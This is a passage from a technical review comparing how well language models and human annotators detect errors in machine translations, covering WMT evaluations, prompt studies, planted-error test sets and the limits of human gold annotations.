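|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Annotator B | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Partial credit makes the estimates approximate. In the vegetable example, the program raised two flags for two gold marks, but 100% divided by 79% gives 1.26 instead of 1. The estimate is too high when a program's flags are longer than the gold marks and too low when they are shorter.

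Even so, none of the four models comes close to 0.37. Haiku, which raised the fewest flags, raised about one for every two human marks in the 2023 data. Qwen raised about as many flags as the human annotators, and far more in the 2022 English–German data. The gap in counts therefore depends on the program, and some programs raise more flags than the annotators.

Although Qwen flagged more in that case, it scored below the humans on both measures. Its recall was 38.9% against their 44%, and its precision of 23.6% was little more than half of theirs. In Chinese–English, by contrast, Haiku had the highest precision of all six raters and the lowest recall. It apparently flagged the clearest errors but missed many others that professionals mark.

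### The same model with a better prompt

A program may fail to report errors because it can't recognise them or because its instructions led it not to report them. *Beyond Prompts*, a study from the Russian technology company Yandex, gives evidence on this by changing the prompt while keeping the same model.

The Yandex team collected 600 English–Russian translations and had three professional linguists annotate each one using RATE, a protocol with five severity levels. The team used two of the three annotations as gold standards, scored the third linguist and the programs against each, and averaged the results. It counted any overlap of at least one character as a match, which favours raters who mark long spans, but it also checked its results under other matching rules.

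With the GEMBA-MQM prompt from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a recall of 24.6%, about half of the third linguist's 46.8%. With the Yandex team's prompt, the same model's recall was 51.5%. Its precision also rose, from 43.0% to 46.2%, slightly above the linguist's 44.3%. The model could evidently detect many of the errors it missed with the older prompt.

Tests with the slightly older GPT-5.2 show where the improvement came from:

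| Prompt for GPT-5.2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM with its original examples | 42.1% | 19.9% |
| GEMBA-MQM instructions with two new examples | 39.4% | 31.0% |
| New, short instructions without examples | 48.3% | 26.5% |
| New, short instructions with the two new examples | 49.6% | 42.4% |

Several linguists had annotated the new examples together and settled their differences, and the team picked two that covered most error categories and severities. When the team used examples from ordinary WMT annotations instead, F1 averaged 37.0, lower than the 39.3 achieved without any examples. Incomplete human annotations may teach a model to overlook errors.

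The team compared its prompts on the same 600 translations that it used for the final scores, so the English–Russian result probably slightly overstates how well the finished prompt works. Testing that prompt on other data is fairer. The table gives precision and recall in percent for a second human annotator and for GPT-5.4 with each prompt. The last column is recall divided by precision, which estimates the number of flags per gold mark under the new prompt.

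| Test data | Second human | GEMBA-MQM prompt | New prompt | Flags per gold mark, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM, 2023 | 40.7 / 31.8 | 35.5 / 29.9 | 37.1 / 41.5 | 1.1 |
| Chinese–English, MQM, 2023 | 41.5 / 44.5 | 44.3 / 29.3 | 49.5 / 50.6 | 1.0 |
| Czech–German, ESA, 2025 | 36.0 / 21.8 | 22.4 / 17.0 | 22.1 / 39.6 | 1.8 |
| English–Italian, ESA, 2025 | 20.3 / 25.5 | 10.5 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 60.1 | 5.2 |
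| English–Chinese, ESA, 2025 | 18.1 / 15.5 | 12.8 / 33.2 | 10.7 / 61.5 | 5.7 |

With the new prompt, GPT-5.4 had better recall than the second professional on the MQM data in both language pairs. Its precision was also better in Chinese–English but a few points worse in English–German. By this test, a 2026 model with a good prompt no longer trails a second professional in recall on news and similar texts in these languages. Other models did worse with the same prompt. On the English–Russian data, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 41.8% recall but only 17.4% precision, and the Yandex team notes that it flagged more than twice as many errors per segment as the third linguist.

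The ESA results are harder to interpret. The same model with the same prompt raised about one flag per gold mark in the MQM data and more than five in the Italian and Chinese ESA data. Much of that difference must come from the human annotation, because WMT's ESA annotators mark sparingly. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports an English–Russian comparison in which they covered only 21% of the errors that RATE annotators marked. About nine in ten of the model's flags in Italian and Chinese matched no gold mark. Some may be false alarms and others real errors that the annotator left unmarked, and a comparison with a second annotator cannot separate the two.

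### WMT's comparison in 2025

WMT's official 2025 results seem to show that programs have not caught up with human annotators. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a best automatic F1 of 13.5, which is GemSpanEval's average over 16 language pairs. WMT also collected a second round of human marks for the 14 pairs with ESA annotations, and the paper gives its average as 47.5.

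That average does not match the individual results in the same table. The 14 human scores have a plain mean of 40.0, and GemSpanEval's mean over the same 14 pairs is 13.0. The human lead is therefore 27 points rather than 34, though people still score about three times as high.

Another part of the lead comes from how WMT measured agreement. It counted matching characters, so a long mark counts for much more than a short one. A character earned half credit if the two sides disagreed about its severity. Suppose two annotators both mark the same 600-character paragraph as wrong, and each also marks 20 errors of 10 characters, none of which coincide. Each has marked 800 characters and they agree on 600, which gives an F1 of 75%, although they agree on only one of their 21 marks.

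In at least two languages, Maasai (spoken in Kenya and Tanzania) and Egyptian Arabic, annotators often marked whole segments as errors. Many of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in the wrong dialect. Human F1 was 93.4 for Maasai and 78.0 for Egyptian Arabic, far higher than for most other languages.

| Language pairs | Second human, F1 | GemSpanEval, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages as printed | 47.5 | 13.5 |
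| All 14 pairs with a second human | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Without Egyptian Arabic and Maasai | 32.4 | 10.5 |
| English–Japanese alone | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| English–Chinese alone | 12.3 | 6.1 |

In Japanese and Chinese, the two rounds of human marks barely agree. AIP, a rater built on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, scored 10.1 out of 100 in English–Japanese, slightly below the human score of 12.0. When even a professional scores this low, a program's low score is weak evidence of how many errors it missed.

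The human scores may also be too high if the same person annotated a translation twice, because the score then measures that person's consistency with themselves. Lavie and colleagues describe the two rounds as independent, but Perrella and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure different people produced them, so they left these data out of their human comparison.

The separate figures for precision and recall may not reliably show whether the WMT raters missed errors or raised false alarms. Lavie and colleagues give GemSpanEval an average precision of 28% and a recall of 11%. When Perrella and colleagues re-scored the ESA pairs with partial credit, they got a precision of 6% and a recall of 34% for the same system. AIP's figures change in the opposite direction. Lavie and colleagues report 10% precision and 20% recall for AIP, which they find odd because its developers had instructed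 the models to flag only high-confidence errors. In the re-scored results, AIP is more precise than GemSpanEval, as those instructions would suggest.

Different ways of counting could explain some of this, but the precision and recall columns in the WMT table are most likely swapped, which would not change F1. The re-scored figures imply that GemSpanEval raised between five and six flags for each ESA mark, much as GPT-5.4 did in Italian and Chinese. GemSpanEval was trained on MQM annotations, which usually mark more errors than ESA annotations do. Its low F1 against ESA annotators would then come mainly from flagging text they did not mark, rather than from missing errors they had marked.

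### Contrastive annotation at WMT 2026

For its 2026 task, WMT (2026) changed both the annotation protocol and the measure. The gold marks come from contrastive ESA (cESA), in which an annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. The annotator marks and scores each translation as in ordinary ESA, except that the scores go in steps of five and the guidelines describe what each range means. For example, a translation scored between 45 and 60 conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision.

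*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the protocol with professional translators on English–Japanese texts. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points.

One argument for the design is that an error in one translation alerts the annotator to the same error in another. Annotators should then find more errors when they see several translations together, but they marked 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on the screen and 1.9 with one. In *Beyond Prompts*, by contrast, native Russian speakers without training in translation found 39% of the errors the experts marked when they saw two translations together and 32% when they saw one at a time, with almost the same precision. It is therefore unclear whether cESA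 makes the gold annotation more complete. Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement on scores, not on error spans, so their trial doesn't show whether two cESA annotators mark the same words.

The new measure uses partial credit and pooled counts, as Perrella and colleagues recommend, and gives a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one. The strict annotator marked two major and two minor errors in the vegetable sentence, so a program that flags only "Schmalz" has 25% recall when all errors count equally. The new weights raise this to 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 40%. Programs that skip small matters of style will therefore score higher.

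WMT held its conference at the end of October 2026, but its page for the error-marking task contains no official results. The scores participants saw on submission came from comparing their entries with a simple baseline program, so they do not measure agreement with people. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* predates the release of the human annotations, so it reports no precision or recall against them.

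The released annotations allow only a limited comparison with a second human. According to *In the Blind*, just 19.2% of the combinations of segment and translation system have more than one round of annotation. For the rest, researchers can score a program against one annotator but have no second annotator's score to judge it by.

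## Which errors automatic raters miss

Recall counts a misplaced comma and a reversed instruction equally. A rater with 40% recall might find most serious mistranslations and miss the punctuation errors, or the reverse, and the figure alone would not show which. Researchers can find out by measuring agreement with human annotators separately for each severity and category of error. They can also insert errors into translations and check which ones a rater flags.

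### Major and minor errors

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple compared human annotators with four language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss 120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 397B. The human annotations were WMT's MQM annotations from 2023, its ESA annotations from 2025, and Apple's MQM annotations of web texts in 70 language pairs. The models received guidelines adapted from the human ones, but no worked examples, because these had not improved agreement.

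For scores and error counts, the team measured how well the human annotations agreed with each other, then replaced one person's annotations at a time with a model's. If agreement stays the same, the model's annotations match the remaining ones as well as the replaced person's did.

For individual marks, the team calculated F1 between each model and each human annotation, and between the human annotations. Two marks match if they share at least one character and have the same severity (first two rows of the table) or category (other rows).

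| Error type | WMT 2023: two humans | WMT 2023: model and human | Web texts: two humans | Web texts: model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.09 |
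| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |

On the WMT texts, Gemini and gpt-oss both scored 0.43 on major errors, only 0.02 away from the score for two humans. That difference is statistically significant but hardly matters in practice. On minor errors, Gemini was the best model, but its score of 0.17 was only about half the human score. On the web texts, Gemini agreed with people about major errors slightly more than they agreed with each other, but it still scored lower than they did on minor ones.

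These are F1 values, so they don't show whether a model overlooked minor errors or flagged different ones. A model that finds a major error but calls it minor also loses points in both severity rows. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) notes that the 2023 AutoMQM prompt already had high recall on major errors.

The punctuation scores are probably too low. The models had to give the position of each error, but at least 80% of these positions did not match the flagged text. The team therefore searched for the flagged text and used its first occurrence. If a model flags only a comma, this method places the error at the first comma in the segment. The English–German segments average 144 words, so a correct flag would usually be moved to the wrong comma and count as both a false alarm and a missed error.

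Differences in where errors were marked can't explain the whole gap on minor errors, though. Almaghout and colleagues also compared how many minor errors each annotator marked per segment, regardless of position, and people still agreed with each other much more than with the models.

Among meaning errors, omissions were harder for the models than mistranslations. In the WMT texts, the models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, but only Gemini came near it on omissions, scoring 0.30 against 0.36 for humans. The other three models scored between 0.06 and 0.15. An omission leaves no wrong words in the translation, so a rater has to notice that part of the source is missing.

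The near-tie on major errors also disappears in WMT's 2025 data, where two humans scored 0.32 and the models 0.21 or 0.22. On minor errors, the humans scored 0.23 and the models 0.12 to 0.16. The data cover 14 language pairs, including several with few speakers or little training text. In one pair, the models and the annotators gave opposite verdicts on most translations.

### The wrong kind of Arabic

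WMT asked for translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, but Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language of the Arab world. They counted a translation as in the wrong variety if an annotator gave it a score of zero and marked a single error span.

The guidelines told annotators to score translations in the wrong language variety as zero, and they did so consistently. The team measured agreement on scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha between humans was above 0.90 for every type of text. With a model in the group it was negative, because the models gave these translations high scores for accuracy even though their prompt included the same instruction.

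Programs that mark spans had the same problem. In the WMT results that Lavie and colleagues published, no automatic rater scored above 21 out of 100 on character-level F1 in Egyptian Arabic, where a second human scored 78. AIP scored 4.6, its lowest result in any language. Its developers had instructed it to mark only the smallest stretch of text responsible for an error, which would limit its score even if it detected that a translation was in the wrong variety of Arabic.

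An Egyptian reader could understand most of these translations, so this isn't a meaning error in the usual sense. But it matters to a customer who ordered dialogue for an Egyptian film. It also distorts scores, because a translation that should get zero gets a score near the top of the scale. It adds little to the gap in the number of marks, since the annotator makes only one mark per segment.

If the models trailed humans by 0.6 in Egyptian Arabic, one of 14 language pairs, that pair alone would add 0.04 to the average gap, which was about 0.10 for major errors in 2025. Egyptian Arabic may therefore account for part of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 results.

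The problem also affects other languages. In the 70-pair web data, two humans scored 0.21 on passages in the wrong language, and the models scored between 0.00 and 0.13. A separate language check before judging the translation might catch many such cases. Egyptian Arabic is in one of the eight language pairs that WMT asked participants to prioritise in 2026, so the results should show whether newer raters still have this weakness.

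### How researchers plant errors

Someone who plants an error in a translation knows where it is, so measuring recall no longer depends on an annotator's judgment. These errors are in the translation itself, unlike the false marks that Riley and colleagues planted.

The usual method starts with a presumably correct translation, often a human reference. A person or program changes one thing and records its position. With the vegetable sentence, one could replace "Mangold" (chard) with "Schmalz" (lard) in a correct German version. A rater that flags "Schmalz" has found the error.

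Researchers can insert errors in numbers and units with simple rules, but they often use a language model to change the meaning. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) prompts a model to act as a "Translation Corruption Engine" and damage a perfect translation to a chosen degree. At level 2 the model leaves out a detail, and at level 5 it writes a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

A third method reuses existing examples. Span-ACES is a test set of translation pairs, each with one good translation and one containing a specific error. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues made a cleaner version with fewer accidental, unlabeled errors. They found the difference between the good and the faulty translation, made the same change in a human reference, and discarded examples with several differences or no clear place for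 the change. This left 1,407 items. Manual judgments matched GPT-5.2's verdict in 165 of 178 checked cases, and most of the disagreements were borderline.

### The same models on planted and natural errors

Thellmann and colleagues tested three models on their cleaned Span-ACES set and on ordinary translations from EU20. EU20 consists of test questions for language models that the translation service DeepL translated from English into 20 European languages. Professionals annotated 225 of these texts in nine languages, with one annotator per language.

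Some of the translation errors in EU20 change the answer to the question they appear in. In a Danish item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian item, feet became metres, which made the calculation wrong. In a French item, "wrong" in the moral sense became "faux", which means "false".

On EU20, a flag counted as correct if its overlap with a human mark covered at least 80% of the shorter span. For the planted errors, the table uses a tolerant rule, under which a flag had to contain the whole error but could extend up to three tokens beyond it on each side. All results are for the team's improved prompt, except those for xCOMET, which has no prompt.

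| Rater | Recall on EU20 | Recall on planted meaning errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | not tested |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | not tested |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 55% |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 8% | 36% |

All three models tested on both datasets found planted errors at least four times as often as they reproduced human marks. Different matching rules may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. When a flag had to match the planted error exactly, recall fell to 42% for Mistral-Large, 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 12% for LLaMA-4, but this was still higher than each model's recall on EU20.

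The texts also differ. A planted item has one definite error, while an EU20 text can have several, including matters of style that another professional might not have marked. EU20 texts are also fairly long, averaging 57 to 166 tokens depending on the source. Omissions may lower the EU20 figures further, because annotators marked them only in the English source and the matching rule requires a position in the translation.

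A small part of the planted set, 252 German items, tests fluency instead of meaning. The errors are in pronouns and similar words that refer back to something else in the text. The three models found 47% to 67% of these errors, and two of them did better on these than on meaning errors. Models can therefore find fluency errors that are definite, which suggests that the low agreement on minor errors in the Apple study comes more from those errors being debatable than from a general inability to judge language.

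GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors the annotator marked in EU20, and its F1 of 0.55 implies that about 73% of its flags were right by the annotator's standard. It raised about six flags for every ten human marks. xCOMET found a third of the marks, but only about 25% of its flags were right. When the team read some of the texts, they noticed that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning, so the errors it missed weren't all matters of style.

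The F1 score for GPT-5.2 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian. With 25 texts and one annotator per language, this range could reflect how strict each annotator was as much as how capable the model is in each language.

### Farm manuals and false alarms

A rater that flags every word finds every planted error, so a useful test also needs clean text. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, October 2026) shows how much including clean text can change the results. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in the translated manuals of two farm machines, in 24 languages. A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, had to compare each passage with the English version and report any difference in meaning.

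The test also included 2,016 unaltered passages and 432 harmless edits, such as replacing a decimal point with a comma. Without further training, the model flagged 19% of the planted errors and 19% of the unaltered passages, which is no better than guessing. Given three worked examples, it flagged 99% of the unaltered passages. A model that flags almost everything would score nearly perfectly on a test with only planted errors.

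Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, with errors planted in them. The trained model found 91% of the errors in the test, but it also flagged 3.4% of the unaltered passages and 12.7% of the harmless edits.

| Planted error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 hours → 300 hours | 85% |
| Unit | 85 Nm → 85 N | 62% |
| Opposite word | switch off → switch on | 93% |
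| Weaker obligation | must → should | 96% |
| Removed negation | must not → may | 98% |
| Removed condition | "after cleaning" deleted | 97% |

The checker was best at finding errors like those in its training data, which included numbers that were doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, but none that were divided by ten. It found only 4% to 55% of numbers that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never detected when "Nm" became "N". A simple program that compares the numbers and units in the two texts caught all of these errors, but it also flagged 38% of the harmless edits.

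Because most passages in a professionally translated manual are fine, even a false alarm rate of 3.4% can produce more false alerts than correct ones. If ten passages in a thousand contain an error, the checker would find about nine of them and also flag about 34 of the 990 good ones, so only about one alert in five would be right.

The checker did worse on real text. Oksanen examined the 20 alerts it raised on 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and only one identified a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". Ten came from a normal Finnish way of expressing obligation, which the checker treated as "should". The other nine flagged a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same meaning another way.

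Oksanen also read 20 passages that the checker had not flagged. One contained an added word, and another had been paired with the wrong English text. If one in 20 of all the unflagged passages had an added word or a similar difference, the checker would have missed about 24 such passages and found one. One case is far too few to support an estimate, but it shows that 91% recall on planted errors is a poor guide to recall on natural ones.

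### When planted errors are too easy or too strange

Planted errors tend to be simpler than real mistranslations, which may run through a whole sentence. In Oksanen's test, automatic filters rejected any change that affected more than one place in a passage, and another language model had to confirm that the intended change was there. The filters therefore favoured short changes in one place. Oksanen checked 30 rejected Finnish examples and found that 26 were valid errors.

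Some planted errors are also implausible. One, made by removing a negation, is an instruction to "transport people on the machine", and another is a statement that the maximum permitted speed may be exceeded. A rater could flag these as absurd without comparing them carefully with the source. Others may not be errors at all, because a Czech or Slovenian sentence can stay negative after one negative word is removed if another, such as "nobody", remains. A rater that correctly ignores such a sentence would lose recall.

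Some other test sets now include clean translations as controls. *TransClean* (2026), which tests whether programs can remove unwanted additions from a language model's translation, has 2,200 clean translations and 6,600 with planted noise. In 2026, WMT also added a task in which raters must decide whether a segment is free of errors. Its results would show how often raters flag errors in natural translations that WMT's annotators judged error-free.

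Tests of current models are scarcer. Thellmann and colleagues ran only the three older models on the planted errors, not GPT-5.2, and developers already use newer models. In *North Small Translate* (2026), for example, Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its own translation model without reference translations. High recall on planted errors from a model of this generation would be more informative than another result from GPT-4o-mini, provided the test also measured false alarms.

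### WMT's challenge sets

WMT invites researchers to submit challenge sets, collections of difficult examples meant to expose weaknesses in automatic raters. The four sets from 2025 tested the scores raters give, rather than the error spans they mark, so they can't be used to measure recall. But they show that a rater can give a high score to a translation with an obvious error.

CoDrift contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that widely used raters such as CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. The irrelevant text is a serious meaning error that a human comparing the translation with the source would be unlikely to miss. MSLC25, a much smaller set, tested raters on empty translations and text in the wrong language, and some raters gave the empty translations unexpected scores.

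GAMBIT+ tests for false alarms instead. It pairs translations that differ only in the gender of a person identified by their job, when the source doesn't specify gender. Both versions are correct and should get nearly the same score, but all ten raters in the analysis showed statistically significant differences. Most scored the masculine version higher in general, but the feminine version higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. The average difference ranged from less than 4% for some raters to more than 100% for one.

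The fourth set, SSA-MTE, compares automatic scores with human ones in 11 language pairs that involve African languages, and has no planted errors. For most raters the correlation was below 0.4, and it was only about 0.1 for translation between Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Near-human results on mistranslations in German or Chinese may therefore not hold for languages with little training data.

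In 2026, WMT invited challenge sets for error marking too.

### How much of the gap concerns meaning?

The F1 values in the Apple study allow a rough estimate of how much of the automatic raters' shortfall comes from minor errors. On the 2023 WMT texts, Gemini trailed human annotators by 0.02 on major errors and by 0.16 on minor ones. If both severities were equally common, minor errors would account for 0.16 / 0.18, or 89%, of the shortfall. The same calculation gives 89% for gpt-oss, 84% for Qwen and 59% for DeepSeek. Minor errors were more common in these texts, so the true shares are probably higher. However, F1 values don't add up the way counts do, and the problem with positions makes the gap on minor errors look larger than it is.

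For the better models on well-resourced languages, most of the gap consists of minor errors. Many of these are debatable, but not all are matters of taste. Agreement between humans fell from 0.45 on major errors to 0.33 on minor ones, a drop of about a quarter. If Gemini's score had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 0.32 on minor errors instead of 0.17. Disagreement among humans therefore explains a little under half of the model's drop. The rest could come from misplaced flags, professional conventions the model hasn't learned, or real errors it missed.

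Punctuation probably involves all three. Two humans agreed on punctuation errors more than on grammar or awkward style, which suggests that many punctuation marks follow rules that a program could learn. Their agreement on awkward style was only 0.19, so when a model misses a phrase that one annotator marked as awkward, the other annotator may not have marked it either.

The meaning errors that automatic raters miss are fewer but more serious, and which ones they miss depends heavily on the model. Gemini scored five times as high as DeepSeek on omissions in the WMT texts, although both had nearly the same score on mistranslations. Anyone using an automatic rater for instructions or contracts would need to test it on omitted conditions, changed numbers and the wrong language variety, since a rater with a good overall F1 could still fail on any of them.

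## How many errors human annotators miss

All the comparisons by error type depend on human marks, but people miss errors too, sometimes even nonsense. When Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA and MQM on English–German translations, they replaced part of some translations with random words, with an effect like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators marked the nonsense in 56% of cases, and MQM professionals in 76%.

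Some of the ESA annotators probably noticed the nonsense but did not mark it. They also scored each translation, and the damaged version scored lower than the original in 86% of cases. An annotator who noticed nothing would still score it lower about half the time, so the 86% is consistent with annotators noticing the damage in about 72% of cases but marking it in only 56%. An unmarked error is missing from the gold annotation whether or not the annotator noticed it.

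### More time and more skill

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compares three groups who annotated the same English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation. The 497 segments each had seven machine translations and one human translation. The first group, WMT's annotators, used ESA. Yandex's in-house evaluators later annotated the translations again, also using ESA. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but didn't need a degree or any experience in translation. The third group was 13 professional translators who had passed editing tests and interviews. They used RATE, the protocol with five severity levels.

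| Group | Protocol | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| In-house evaluators | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Expert translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

(RATE's lowest severity, for negligible or arguable errors, accounts for the experts' remaining 0.33.)

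The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators under the same protocol, so the protocol can't be the main reason for the difference. But the in-house evaluators had more examples in their guidelines and saw all eight translations of a segment together. The experts marked 40% more errors than the in-house evaluators, but nearly all of the additional errors were minor, and the two groups marked almost the same number of major errors.

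The reason the experts marked more errors is less clear, because they differed from the in-house evaluators in both training and protocol. The Yandex researchers acknowledge this and say they could not afford to have the same people try every protocol.

The times are also less comparable than they look, because the 34 seconds come from the English–German trial by Kocmi and colleagues, not from the people who annotated these Russian translations. The experts' 6.3 minutes also include choosing among eleven error categories and writing comments. Dividing errors by minutes gives about 1.4 errors per minute for the in-house evaluators and 0.7 for the experts.

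Better instructions can lead annotators to mark more errors without much extra time. In the smaller of their two trials of contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues gave annotators clearer guidelines and an interactive tutorial, but still showed them one translation at a time. The annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, and took 167 seconds instead of 151.

### What the overlap table hides

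The RATE study also measured how many of each group's errors the other groups found, and did the same for two programs, xCOMET and GEMBA-MQM (running on GPT-4o). Each row below is one group's list of errors, and each column gives the share of that list that another group or program also marked.

| Errors marked by | WMT annotators | In-house evaluators | Experts | GEMBA-MQM | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
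| WMT annotators | – | 88% | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| In-house evaluators | 25% | – | 65% | 49% | 36% |
| Experts | 21% | 52% | – | 44% | 33% |

GEMBA-MQM found about twice as many expert-identified errors as WMT's hurried annotators did, but fewer than the careful in-house evaluators did.

The percentages are too high, though, because a segment with no errors on the list counts as 100% covered. WMT's annotators made too few marks to have found more than 14% of the experts' errors if each mark matches only one, but the table gives them 21%. Long marks that touch several errors might explain some of the difference, but the rule for segments without errors probably explains most of it.

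The rule matters most in the first row, because WMT's annotators marked so little. *Beyond Prompts* used a different set of English–Russian translations and pooled the counts, so empty segments earn no credit. There, the experts confirmed only 62% of the marks made by WMT's annotators, compared with 90% in the table. If the true figure were 62% in the earlier study too, 74% of the segments would have to be empty to raise the average to 90%:

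0.74 × 100% + 0.26 × 62% = 90%

If the share of empty segments were the same, GEMBA-MQM's 85% would mean it found about 43% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, and xCOMET's 81% would mean it found about 28%. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different translations, but the high figures in the first row are clearly poor evidence that programs find nearly everything a hurried annotator finds.

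The table also gives no precision for the programs, so it says nothing about their false alarms.

### How much do experts miss?

*Beyond Prompts* reports the missing precision figures, again with two expert linguists as the gold standard. The last column covers only errors those linguists rated as major.

| Rater | Precision | Recall | Recall on major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 26.6% |
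| Native speakers without translation training | 46.4% | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| A third expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| xCOMET | 36.4% | 18.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4, GEMBA-MQM prompt | 43.0% | 24.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, new prompt | 46.2% | 51.5% | 74.7% |
| Three models combined | 45.8% | 60.3% | 82.0% |

WMT's annotators missed almost three quarters of the major errors, so their misses can't all be put down to taste. Even with the old GEMBA-MQM prompt, GPT-5.4 found twice as many errors as the annotators did. The best set-up runs three models separately and has a language model merge their lists of errors. It found 60% of the errors with about the same precision as the third expert, though choosing the prompts on the same translations inflates this result too.

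The third expert matched under half of the other experts' marks. This is also a rough estimate of the share of all errors that an expert finds. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. They tag one catch, release it, and see what share of the tagged fish turns up in the next catch. If the second catch contains 47% of the tagged fish, it probably contains about 47% of all the fish.

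The deletions and planted errors in the experiment by Riley and colleagues suggested that between 18% and 31% of human marks are false. If the same share is false here, and a second expert never repeats a false mark, the estimate of an expert's recall of real errors rises to between 57% and 68%. A careful expert would then miss roughly a third to two fifths of the real errors.

The true share of missed errors could be higher. Errors that are easy for one expert to find are usually easy for another, and comparing their annotations doesn't reveal errors too subtle for either to notice.

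### The same error, marked only once

An annotator may also mark an error in one system's translation of a sentence and miss the same error in another system's translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how often this happens. They had professionals annotate WMT news translations under MQM, first one translation at a time and later two side by side.

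| Setting | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time | 27% | 45% |
| Side by side, the two translations shown together | 68% | 79% |
| Side by side, the two translations shown in different pairs | 47% | 64% |

Differences between people can't explain the low figures in the first row, because it compares each annotator's marks with their own. If an annotator catches each of an error's two occurrences with probability q, independently, they will mark both in q / (2 − q) of the shared errors they mark at least once. From the first row, q is about 42% in Chinese–English and 62% in English–German. It would be lower if some errors are easier to spot than others. Some of these lapses must be changes of mind about borderline cases, but an annotator who applies one standard and looks carefully should do much better.

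When annotators saw two translations together, the total number of errors they marked in Chinese–English fell from 13,275 to 9,779. The drop came from minor errors, while major accuracy errors, which distort the meaning, rose from 2,120 to 3,027. In English–German, the total and the number of major accuracy errors hardly changed.

Annotators had already marked some of the new accuracy errors, but as terminology or style errors. But when Song and colleagues read 50 segments from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked the first time. Comparing translations helps most with errors in meaning, perhaps because a difference between two translations suggests that one of them is wrong.

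The side-by-side work took about 20% longer per translation. It was also done in 2024, a year after the single-translation work, and the annotators' habits may have changed in between. Minor marks fell sharply in only one language pair, which suggests that something besides the layout contributed.

### Suggestions from a program

Another way to help annotators is to show them what a program has flagged. In the trial of AI-assisted ESA by Zouhar and colleagues, translators who corrected GPT-4's error lists ended up with more than three times as many marked errors as people working alone. Time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but mainly because GPT-4 had already marked most of the errors.

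The extra marks could be errors that the annotators would otherwise have missed, or suggestions that they accepted too easily. The published editing statistics imply that annotators deleted about a fifth of GPT-4's marks and added about 0.4 of their own per segment, close to the 0.45 that people marked without help. Most of the increase therefore comes from GPT-4 marks that the annotators kept.

Several results suggest that the assisted annotators were right to accept many of these marks. WMT's MQM annotators had found 3.37 errors per segment in the same texts, so there were many real errors to mark. The assisted annotators' scores also had a higher rank correlation with WMT's MQM scores (0.29) than those of unassisted ESA annotators did (0.24).

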